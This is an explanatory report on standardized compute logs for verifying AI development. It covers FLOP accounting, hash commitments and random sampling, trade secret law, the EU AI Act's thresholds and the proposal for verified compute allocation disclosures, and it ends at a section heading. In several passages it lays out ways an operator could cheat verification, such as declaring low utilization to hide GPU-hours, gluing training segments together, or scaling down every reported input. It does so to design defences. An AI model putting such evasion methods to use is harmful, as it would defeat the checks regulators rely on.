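# Standardized Compute Logs for AI Training and Inference: Verification and Trade Secrets

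## What a compute log records and why companies keep it secret

A compute log records which AI chips ran, when, for how long and for what declared purpose. AI companies already hold most of this information, since cloud providers bill by the chip-hour and teams inside a company share the same machines. Several researchers now propose that outsiders, such as a regulator, an auditor or a rival government, also use it to check a company's statements about how it builds and runs its models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers, describes verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another.

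Computing power attracts this attention because it is physical. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, but chips fill buildings, draw power and come from very few factories. The Board says one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three things for AI companies to measure publicly, including how they divide their compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's reason, that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

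The trouble is that a log detailed enough for a verifier to check is often detailed enough for a competitor to learn from.

### Pre-training, inference and experiments

A workload is one job or service running on chips. Pre-training is the long first stage of building a language model, in which the model predicts text from a huge dataset and a program adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights) after each batch of predictions. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, wrote that pre-training used hundreds or thousands of specialized chips, joined by fast connections, over weeks or months. But by early 2025 the most advanced projects were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A developer completes few runs of this size, so pre-training appears in a log as a handful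 of very large entries.

Inference means running a trained model to get an output, such as a reply to a customer. One request takes seconds or minutes, but a popular service answers requests constantly, so its log fills with vast numbers of small, similar records. Inference also needs far less traffic between chips than training does, so an operator can spread it over many sites. Companies also run inference for their own use. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a ledger of all its computing. They count evaluations, in-house coding agents and rollouts as internal inference. Rollouts are trial answers that a model produces so that a training program can reward the good ones. A chip does the same kind of work for a rollout as for other inference, even though the company is using it for training, which is one reason a log needs a field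 for purpose.

The remaining runs are experiments, which test a new architecture, dataset or training method. Their sizes vary enormously, but most are much smaller than the final training run, and many fail. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute each took to develop. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. Barnett nevertheless doubts that compute caps alone would dramatically slow such work, which suggests that a search for large log entries could miss important research.

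Research accounts for most compute spending at Anthropic, the one large developer with recent public accounts. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Epoch AI, a research group, used press reports to estimate that 2025 spending was $4.1 billion on training and research and $2.7 billion on inference. A log that covered only the public service would therefore miss more than half of the compute used.

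### FLOP, GPU-hours and utilization

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that AI models use. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, whatever it computes. Converting between the two requires the chip's utilization, which engineers define in two ways. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of the chip's peak speed used for operations the model needs. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation, including repeats. Repeats are common in training because recomputing an intermediate result is often faster than fetching it from memory.

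Suppose an operator trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, or word fragments. A standard rule of thumb for this kind of model allows 6 FLOP per parameter per token: 2 for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and 4 for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. The model therefore needs

6 × 10¹⁰ × (6 × 10¹¹) = 3.6 × 10²² FLOP.

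The operator uses 1,000 chips for 25 hours, which makes 25,000 GPU-hours. If each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the cluster's ceiling over that time is

25,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 9 × 10²² FLOP,

and MFU comes to 3.6 / 9, or 40%. If the chips also repeated the whole forward pass to save memory, they performed 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. That is 4.8 × 10²² in all, and an HFU of about 53%.

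The difference matters to a verifier because an operator could use it to hide work. If its engineers had reached an MFU of 50%, it would need only 20,000 GPU-hours for the same model. By declaring 40%, it could hide 5,000 GPU-hours of other work inside an entry whose model, data and result were all genuine. The verifier also has no standard value to rely on. Baker and colleagues put utilization anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. They say that training commonly achieves an MFU of about 50%, and that the two measures are normally the same in inference. GPU-hours are also hard to compare, since a new chip does more computation in an hour than an old one. Dean and Larsen suggest converting them all into a common unit, such as the hour of an Nvidia H100.

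### Declared and undeclared work

Baker and colleagues provide a framework for understanding what a log can and cannot do. In their framework, an operator, which they call the "Prover", declares its large clusters and what it uses them for, and a verifier must decide whether to believe the declarations.

An operator can lie about the work it declares, for example by logging a forbidden training run as customer service. It can also log the forbidden run truthfully and hope that nobody notices the missing approval. The verifier therefore has to check that the declaration is accurate and, separately, that the work meets the rules' requirements. The second check may require testing the model or examining the data.

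Undeclared work has no log entry to examine, so verifiers need different evidence to detect it. The work may run on known chips, during hours that the operator left out of the log or covered with exaggerated entries, or in a data center that the verifier doesn't know about.

If all declared large-scale work complies, and no undeclared large-scale work exists, then all large-scale work complies. The framework uses "large-scale" to mean roughly what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. A sensible cheater will exploit the weakest check, so even an excellent audit of declared jobs adds little if nobody has counted the chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a small violation in the declared work and another outside it might together amount to a large one, so they suggest stricter thresholds for each check to leave a margin.

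How much of this a verifier needs depends on the claim. An operator can show that it ran a certain safety test by producing only the record of that test, but to show that it did not train a certain model, it must account for everything its chips did. Shavit takes this approach, ruling out a forbidden training run partly by proving which other runs took place. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that the same problem arises with restrictions that don't mention compute, such as a delay before a company may use a new model internally, because the obvious way to evade them is to carry out the prohibited activity on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

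A compute log cannot show by itself whether it is complete. The verifier needs a separate figure for total compute, from a count of chips or from power meters, to compare with the sum of the log's entries. This comparison is called compute accounting.

### Commitments and random samples

A log is weak evidence if the operator can rewrite it after hearing which entries the verifier wants to see. Cryptographic commitments make such changes detectable and take little computation. The operator puts each record through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and gives the verifier only the string. Changing one digit of the record produces a completely different string, and if the hash function is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct a second record that matches the first string. When the operator later reveals the record,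 the verifier hashes it and checks that the result matches the original string.

Many compute records have few plausible values (a chip type, a round number of hours, one of a dozen project names), so a rival who got hold of the hashes could hash likely entries until one matched. To prevent this, the operator adds a long random number to each record before hashing it, and reveals the number only along with the record.

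A commitment binds the operator to a statement even if the statement is false. So the verifier has to test some records, usually by re-execution, which means running a piece of the logged work again to see whether it gives the recorded result. For training, Baker and colleagues would re-run the stretch between two neighboring checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. For inference, they would feed a sample of the recorded prompts back into the declared model.

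Repeating every computation is impractical, so verifiers repeat only a sample. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system for rival states based on this kind of recomputation, with the sample drawn at random from records that the operator has already committed to. If the operator could predict the draw before committing, it would make sure that those records were honest and could falsify the rest.

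Let *p* be the share of records that are false and *k* the number the verifier draws. Each draw has a chance of 1 − *p* of landing on an honest record, and all *k* draws do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in a thousand is false (*p* = 0.001) and 3,200 are drawn, the chance of drawing no false records is 0.999^3,200, or about 0.04, so P is about 96%. The same 3,200 draws work for a log of ten million records or ten billion, so the method suits inference. Rarer cheating takes more draws to find. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3/*p* draws, which is 300 if one record in a hundred is false and three million if one in a million is.

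The formula overstates the verifier's chance of detecting false records because it assumes that a false record always fails its test. If the test misses half of them, the effective *p* halves and the 96% falls to about 80%. The formula also ignores the size of each record, so one false entry for a month on 10,000 chips counts the same as one false chatbot reply. A verifier can correct for this by sampling records in proportion to their GPU-hours.

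Pre-training brings a harder problem, which Baker and colleagues take from earlier research. An operator could "glue" genuine segments of different training runs together and present them as a single run. Only the joints between segments would be false. If a run had 10,000 segments and one false joint, a verifier who re-ran 3,200 segments would have only a 32% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues instead recommend testing every segment with methods that take little compute.

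And a sample drawn from the log can never turn up work that the operator left out of it.

### What trade secret law protects

Companies resist handing over logs partly because legal protection for trade secrets depends on keeping them secret. Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, obliges member countries to protect information that meets three conditions. It must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it; it must have commercial value because it is secret; and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The EU Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 repeats this definition almost word for word. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act, also of 2016, similarly requires that the holder take reasonable measures to keep the information secret and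 that the information have independent economic value because others do not know it and cannot find it out by proper means.

Under TRIPS and the Directive, the precise combination of parts can be secret even if each part is well known, so a training recipe assembled entirely from published techniques may qualify as a trade secret. The law forbids theft and breach of confidence, but it allows a competitor to discover the same thing independently or by taking apart a product it has bought. Once a secret is out, a court can award damages and may order whoever misused it to stop, but it cannot make the information secret again.

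A company can normally disclose its log to someone who owes it a duty of confidentiality without losing trade secret protection. If an auditor signs a proper confidentiality agreement, that agreement also helps show that the company took reasonable steps to keep the log secret. Publishing the log, or giving it to someone who owes no such duty, can end protection.

When a company gives a trade secret to a regulator, its protection depends largely on the statute that compels the report. The leading American case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about pesticide test data that Monsanto had submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that a company loses its property in a secret by giving it to people with no obligation to protect it. Monsanto kept a property interest in data it had submitted while the statute promised confidentiality, and the government could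 owe compensation for disclosing that data. It had no such claim for data submitted after Congress changed the statute to permit disclosure, because it had known the terms. In Europe, the Directive likewise leaves in place any rule that requires a company to give the authorities information in the public interest, including trade secrets, and any rule that lets the authorities release it. A company therefore can't easily refuse a lawful demand by claiming trade secrecy, so it has good reason to lobby over the statute's confidentiality clause.

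None of this helps much between rival states, where a company has no court it trusts to punish a leak. Baker and colleagues note that international inspection schemes have historically had to avoid leaks that endanger security and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets. Proposals for verification between rivals rely on technical safeguards, such as a trusted cluster that both sides guard or zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

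### The contents companies guard

Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring what chips a company owns and declaring what it does with them. Declaring ownership is less sensitive, since a competitor gains little from knowing where a data center is. Declarations of use contain an AI company's core property, its model weights and algorithms. A thief could benefit from a log even without the weights, which are the most obvious thing to steal.

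| Content | What it is | Where a log exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The number, size and type of a model's layers | Training code, or arithmetic on totals |
| Data mix | The proportions of web text, code, synthetic text and so on | Dataset names and training transcripts |
| Hyperparameters | Settings such as learning rate and batch size | Training transcripts |
| Custom kernels | Small programs written to make one operation fast on one chip | Traffic to and from the chips, software versions |
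| Parallelism layout | How the operator divides a model among chips | Records detailed enough for exact recomputation |
| Efficiency | MFU, or tokens produced per GPU-hour | GPU-hours set beside FLOP or tokens |
| Split of compute | How much each project gets | Any ledger of workloads |

Companies are nervous about disclosing hyperparameters, the settings for a training run, because a competitor who had them could skip the experiments needed to find them. The settings for a large run can fit on a page, yet finding them may have taken months of experiments, most of which failed. Efficiency figures reveal what it costs the company to produce an answer, and so how far it could cut its prices. Inference records may also contain customers' prompts, which the operator has no right to disclose.

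The sensitive fields are often the useful ones. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that a verifier can usually reproduce a model's internal results bit for bit if the operator reports the hardware, software versions, weights, parallelism layout and batch size. Without these details, the verifier must accept an approximate match, which could let a dishonest operator hide extra computation. Much of that list also appears in the table above.

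Companies differ widely in how much of this they keep secret. Meta and DeepSeek disclosed enough about Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 for Barnett to catalogue the innovations in them, and DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models describes its kernel libraries in detail. A company can no longer claim information it has published as a trade secret, though another company may still keep its own version secret.

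Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives outside estimates of how much compute five leading developers use. Anthropic has also published some figures of its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the company's research compute in the week of July 13–20, and research carried out by AI systems took about 12%. A competitor could learn very little from these two percentages, but a project-by-project ledger for the same week would show which ideas the company was prioritizing.

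Coarse figures can still reveal secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns of a "transparency-security tradeoff", which is sharpest when basic facts such as compute capacity might reveal something more sensitive. In the earlier example, anyone who learns that the training run took 3.6 × 10²² FLOP and 600 billion tokens can divide the first number by six times the second to get the model's size, 10 billion parameters. If they also know the GPU-hours and the type of chip, they can calculate the operator's MFU.

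## Reporting only totals: training compute under legal thresholds

The shortest compute log has one line per model, giving the total FLOP used to train it. The EU now expects companies to calculate this figure for large models they offer in Europe, and the US government briefly required something similar. Both used the total to set a threshold above which developers have extra duties.

### The European thresholds

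The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the compute used to train these models. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

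A model normally falls under the chapter if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission picked that figure because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large training set. Narrow models are an exception, so a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the chapter even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. For each covered model, the company must keep technical documentation that includes training compute, training time and energy use, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

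The Act itself sets a higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a model above this threshold may pose "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce any risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects an estimate before training starts. If the estimate is below 10²⁵, the company must keep tracking the total for the rest of the model's life. The notification gives the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describes how the company arrived at it.

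A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its total training compute, but the Commission strongly advises it to support the argument with any other relevant information, such as the architecture, the number of parameters, the number of training examples and the training techniques. A company can therefore reveal far more secrets by trying to leave the category than by entering it.

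These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

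The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, amended the Act in July, mainly by postponing rules for high-risk AI systems. An independent guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, says that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, and the 10²⁵ threshold had by then applied for almost a year. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its publisher keeps up to date, reports that the Commission had still not asked for formal standards on general-purpose models in October 2026. The guidelines are therefore the closest thing to an official counting method.

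### The American threshold

The United States had a compute threshold first, under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues recount this history in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* and argue that a threshold should be a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, since training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

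The clearest legal duties in the United States now come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers it covers. Covered developers must publish safety information about new models and report serious incidents to the state, but the law does not require them to report the compute total. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

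### What goes into the total

For the lower European threshold, a company counts only the compute that directly changed the model's parameters. For the higher one, it adds up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning after the main run.

The cumulative count also covers synthetic data, meaning training material written by another model. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants the count to include the compute used to generate all 100. It makes an exception for synthetic data that anyone can download, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text.

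A company can leave several large items out of the total. It need not count evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), because they only diagnose the model. It can also omit exploratory research, failed experiments, operations repeated to save memory, and the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs it uses to train a smaller one (distillation).

So the total describes pre-training well and post-training fairly well. It contains almost nothing about experiments, and nothing about serving customers.

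### Two ways to estimate it

A company can estimate training compute from its hardware or from the model. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization.

For most language models, the model method uses the earlier rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or C = 6ND for *N* parameters and *D* training tokens. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so *N* should count only those active parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, recommends this approach. The rule is crude but works well. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a detailed calculation that allows for long texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

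Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is 10% below the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose the company used 10,000 chips for 625 hours (26 days), or 6.25 million GPU-hours, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At a utilization of 40%, the hardware method gives the same answer. But utilization is the hardest of the four numbers to determine, and Erben and colleagues put its usual range at 20% to 60%. The Commission's worked examples assume 50%. At that rate, the same GPU-hours come to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the model above the threshold.

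Both answers would be acceptable, since under the guidelines an estimate need only be accurate, in the company's best judgment, to within 30%. A company could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ when the actual figure was anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. The margin is reasonable for a forecast made before training, but it also lets a company near the threshold pick the method that keeps its estimate below the threshold.

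The hardware method can also give a wrong total if a company uses the wrong utilization figure or peak speed. The guidelines exclude repeated operations, so the correct utilization figure is MFU, but the formula's term is only "GPU utilisation". A company that used HFU, which counts them, would overstate its total. Peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, and halving the bits typically doubles it. A log of GPU-hours therefore has to include the number format so that the hours can be converted to FLOP.

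### The dispute over counting rules

The main industry proposal is *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that large AI developers set up. It tries to measure the compute that made the final model capable, and it accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Where several versions of one base model exceed a threshold, the company would report only the best of them about every six months.

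*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles. The first is to count everything the developer spent on the way to the final system. Two others exempt free public resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. The paper also allows reasonable estimates, but calls for an itemized report that auditors can check, separate thresholds for cost and compute, and regular updates to the rules.

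| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated operations | Exclude | Exclude | Count |
| Discarded versions | Exclude | Exclude failed experiments | Count |
| Private synthetic data | No rule | Count | Count |
| Teacher models | No rule | Exclude their training | Count |
| Safety fine-tuning | No rule | Count | Exclude if it only reduces risk |
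| Safety testing | No rule | Exclude | Exclude if it only reduces risk |

The Forum leaves out repeated operations because they save memory without improving the model, which is a fair reason if the total is meant to indicate capabilities. In the example above, repeating the whole forward pass would add 2*ND*, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and raise the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵. Without the exclusion, a developer whose chips are short of memory would cross the threshold while a better-equipped rival training the same model stayed below it. But the exclusion makes verification harder, because the chips performed those operations and any outside measurement of the hardware will include them. To compare that measurement with the reported total, the verifier has to ask the company how much it repeated.

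Discarded versions matter more. If a company trains five candidates and keeps one, the Forum's rule counts only that one in the total. This favors companies that can afford to train many candidates. It also protects them, since a total that included the discarded ones would give rivals some idea of how much experimenting they did. Erben and colleagues support the exclusion because, they argue, such experiments advance the whole field. Casper and colleagues reply that it lets developers hide a substantial part of the work behind a model. Their own rule is hard to apply, as they partly concede, because basic research feeds into many models and nobody has a good way of dividing its compute among them.

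Critics of the industry rules disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose the company in the example used a model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens, kept the best trillion and included them in its 15 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total under the Commission's rule to 1.1 × 10²⁵. If the company publishes the dataset, the total seems to fall back to 9 × 10²⁴. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the developer itself released in roughly the six months before the project began. Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data, because otherwise a company that makes its own data would have a higher total than one that buys it. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the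 Act, whose preamble includes synthetic data generation in the compute to be counted.

Casper and colleagues are most worried about distillation. They note that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, which helped to teach it. They praised the Commission's draft guidelines for counting teacher models, but the final guidelines do not count them. Any developer with a powerful internal model gains from the change, because it can sell a capable student model with a modest compute total. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases, so the teacher may still be regulated.

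Casper and colleagues, who are critics of the industry, want an exemption for safety work so that a threshold does not discourage a company from, for example, training its model to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. Casper and colleagues recognize this difficulty and would require a justification that an auditor can examine.

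Little compute may currently depend on the answer. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people like, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a model with 405 billion parameters. The model's earlier training took nearly 100,000 times as much. But some post-training is far larger. They estimate that it made up about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, mostly to improve the model's reasoning. A safety label would be valuable for work of that size.

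### Checking a declared total

Erben and colleagues recommend that every company report both estimates of training compute, one based on hardware and one based on the model. In 23 cases where developers had published enough to calculate both, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The researchers would use the geometric mean of the two as the final figure (the 'harmonic mean' appears in their annex instead, and is slightly lower) and would treat a tenfold gap between the estimates as evidence of a violation.

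Comparing the two estimates catches careless reports and clumsy lies. It would not catch a company that trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and halved both the token count and the GPU-hours in its report, because both estimates would then be 9 × 10²⁴. Erben and colleagues say that comparing figures cannot detect fraud when all of them come from the company. A third estimate from energy use would help only if the energy figure came from a source other than the company (see "Chip counters and power readings").

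Cloud providers could supply independent evidence. Their billing records already show which customers rent which chips, so providers could tell a regulator how much compute a developer had available and whether the pattern of use looked like a large training run. The available compute sets an upper limit on the run's size, and comparing it with the developer's report would expose the halved GPU-hours described above if the developer could not account for the rest.

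However, Erben and colleagues list several obstacles. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the Act lets the Commission demand such data. A developer could also split a run among several providers. Where the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, the evidence isn't independent.

To detect undeclared runs, the study suggests requiring cloud providers to identify their largest customers, much as banks must, and keeping a map of large clusters. Executive Order 14110 had required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the example. Regulators could also use chip sales records and satellite images. Employees could report violations too, and the Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to them.

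A regulator can also estimate compute from a model's performance, since models trained with more compute tend to score better. An unusually high score for the declared total is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence. The study describes how better data and methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of skill, so an honest company with a good new idea would look the same as one that underreported its compute.

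Even an accurate total would leave most of a company's computing unexplained. A company with 100,000 chips has 876 million GPU-hours to use in a year, and the training run in the example uses 0.7% of them. A total can support the claim that a particular model is above or below a threshold. Claims that the company trained no other large model, or that it spent a given fraction of its compute on safety, need a company-wide report of the kind described in "A ledger of every workload: verified compute allocation disclosures".

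Regulators also have limited time. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because too many models would cross the present one. Their forecasts of how many models would have crossed the present threshold, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007, and the upper end would be a lot of work for 36 people.

### Working out secrets from totals

On its own, a FLOP total tells a competitor roughly how much a company spent on a model and not much else. The trouble starts when a second number is available, as when FLOP and tokens gave away a model's size in the previous section. A rival that knows the number of active parameters instead can work out the size of the training set:

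D = C / 6N = 9 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 10¹¹) = 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens.

It now knows that the company used 150 tokens per active parameter, and therefore how the company balanced model size against the amount of training data.

With the GPU-hours and chip type, the rival can also calculate the MFU, here 40%. The rival can estimate the size of the cluster from the training time, which the Act's documentation also includes. A run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 625 hours needs the equivalent of 4,000 chips at full speed. A rival who guesses that MFU was between 40% and 50% can conclude that the company used 8,000 to 10,000 chips.

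Rounding offers little protection, since two significant figures fix a number to within 5% at worst. The 30% margin hides more, leaving a range of 10.5 to 19.5 trillion tokens for the training set, unless the company calculated its total by multiplying 6, *N* and *D*. In that case, the error cancels out when the rival divides, which gives the exact number of tokens. The notification has to describe the method, so anyone who sees it knows whether this will work.

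A total from the hardware method can be safer. The Commission's guidelines give one language model 370,000 GPU-hours and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but the Commission calculated the FLOP figure by assuming 50% utilization, so dividing it by the GPU-hours only recovers that assumption. The guidelines do not name the models in their examples, but this hides little when they describe a language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens.

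Combining different kinds of work in one total makes these calculations less accurate. If the total includes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for synthetic data, the rival's division gives about 18 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The itemized reports that Casper and colleagues want would remove this inaccuracy by showing the calculation for each activity, but their paper lists information security among the drawbacks of strict accounting. Dual reporting also raises this security concern. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method partly because it keeps architecture and data private, but their cross-check requires both estimates, so a regulator who asks for the inputs will hold *N*, *D*, GPU-hours and MFU together.

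### Confidentiality duties

The leak therefore depends on who receives the numbers. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe how the most sensitive material under the Act goes to the fewest people, who must keep it confidential. Authorities get technical documentation, companies that build on the model get a separate set of information, and the public gets a summary of the training content. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. Since most models will be on that list because of their compute, competitors can usually infer that a listed model's total exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, but not by how much.

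Article 78 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the trade secrets and other confidential business information they obtain, including source code. This requirement has applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models.

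A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 protects companies too well, because authorities may disclose information only where this is "strictly necessary", a phrase the Act does not define, and because a company can often obstruct access simply by claiming confidentiality. This criticism applies more to detailed records than to totals. A company would struggle to keep its FLOP figure from the Commission, because the Act specifically requires it. It could more easily dispute a request for the inputs behind the figure, which the Commission would need to check it.

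## A ledger of every workload: verified compute allocation disclosures

A compute total for one model can leave more than 99% of a company's chip time unexplained. In November 2026 three writers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed that AI companies account for all of it. Under their scheme, called verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), a company logs every workload, sorts the log by purpose and publishes the share of its compute used for each purpose. An outside auditor checks the result. Lifland made the case for the idea on 10 November, and Dean and Larsen published a design a week later. They released it quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

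All three want to slow AI development, which supporters call "pacing". Dean and Larsen want companies to move compute away from "capabilities R&D", the work of making models more capable, and towards customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. In such an explosion, AI systems would build better AI systems at an accelerating rate.

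### The case for counting every job

Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing AI development, short of switching the chips off, depends on a full ledger. For example, a rule might require a company to wait some months before using a new model in its own research. To check compliance, an auditor has to confirm that no internal workload runs the new model and that traffic logged as customers' comes from customers. The auditor also has to investigate whether the company is getting the research done by a model that another company sells, or doing it on chips missing from the log.

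Lifland thinks a rule requiring approval for large training runs would work far better if it also slowed research, because researchers would otherwise go on finding better algorithms while they waited. These improvements would build up into a "software overhang". The company could apply them all at once when it got approval for its next run, and a thief could steal them before then. Slowing research means limiting experiments, so the log would have to cover those as well as the few large training runs.

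A simpler log is enough for blunter rules. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from AI Futures Project, starts with a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models. A government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. An auditor would then only have to separate customers' inference from everything else. If a rule lets some research continue, the auditor also has to sort research by purpose.

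### The fields of the log

The log in Dean and Larsen's design is a database with one entry per workload. Every entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the type of workload:

| Workload | User | Model | Data | Transcript | Feeds into training? | Pointers to other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | Owner | – | Code and datasets | – | – | Jobs and agents it started; the agent that started it |
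| External inference | Customer's key or login | Yes | Number of tokens | If the company retains the text | Yes | – |
| Internal inference | Internal key | Yes | Number of tokens | If the company retains the text | Yes | R&D jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Yes | Number of tokens | If the company retains the text it checks | – | Workloads it monitors |

The fields differ because the four types of workload leave different evidence of their purpose. An R&D job can do almost anything, so an auditor needs the code and the datasets to understand it. One sample entry in the design is a 96,000 GPU-hour job that ran train.py on a dataset called web-mix-v9. The R&D row has no field for the model, presumably because a training run has no finished model to name and many experiments compare several models.

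Inference runs much the same code every time, so the log records the model, the text and the user, which do vary. The user field holds either a customer's login or an API key, which is a string that identifies the software sending the request. An auditor would use this field to separate customers from staff, and the model field to enforce a delay on internal use. In the sample entries, customers use a model called m5 while someone inside the company uses "m6-preview", so anyone who reads the model field also learns that an unreleased model exists.

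Monitoring means running a model that checks other traffic for misuse. The pointers in a monitoring entry show which traffic was checked, so the auditor can compare the token counts of the two. In the sample, the monitoring job read 41 million tokens, the same number as one of the customer entries. A monitoring job that used far more tokens than the traffic it pointed to would need an explanation.

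Pointers matter most where AI agents do research. Park (2026), a Korean-language guide to Anthropic's metrics, reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform alone. An agent may write an experiment, launch it and start more agents to analyze the results. Pointers let an auditor who would otherwise see thousands of apparently unrelated jobs trace a training job back to the agent that launched it and count that agent's inference as part of the same research. A pointer to a job with no entry would also show that the log is incomplete.

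The log has no field for FLOP or utilization, so the company doesn't have to reveal its MFU in training. The log protects inference less well, because dividing an entry's tokens by its GPU-hours gives the company's serving efficiency.

### From the log to a public percentage

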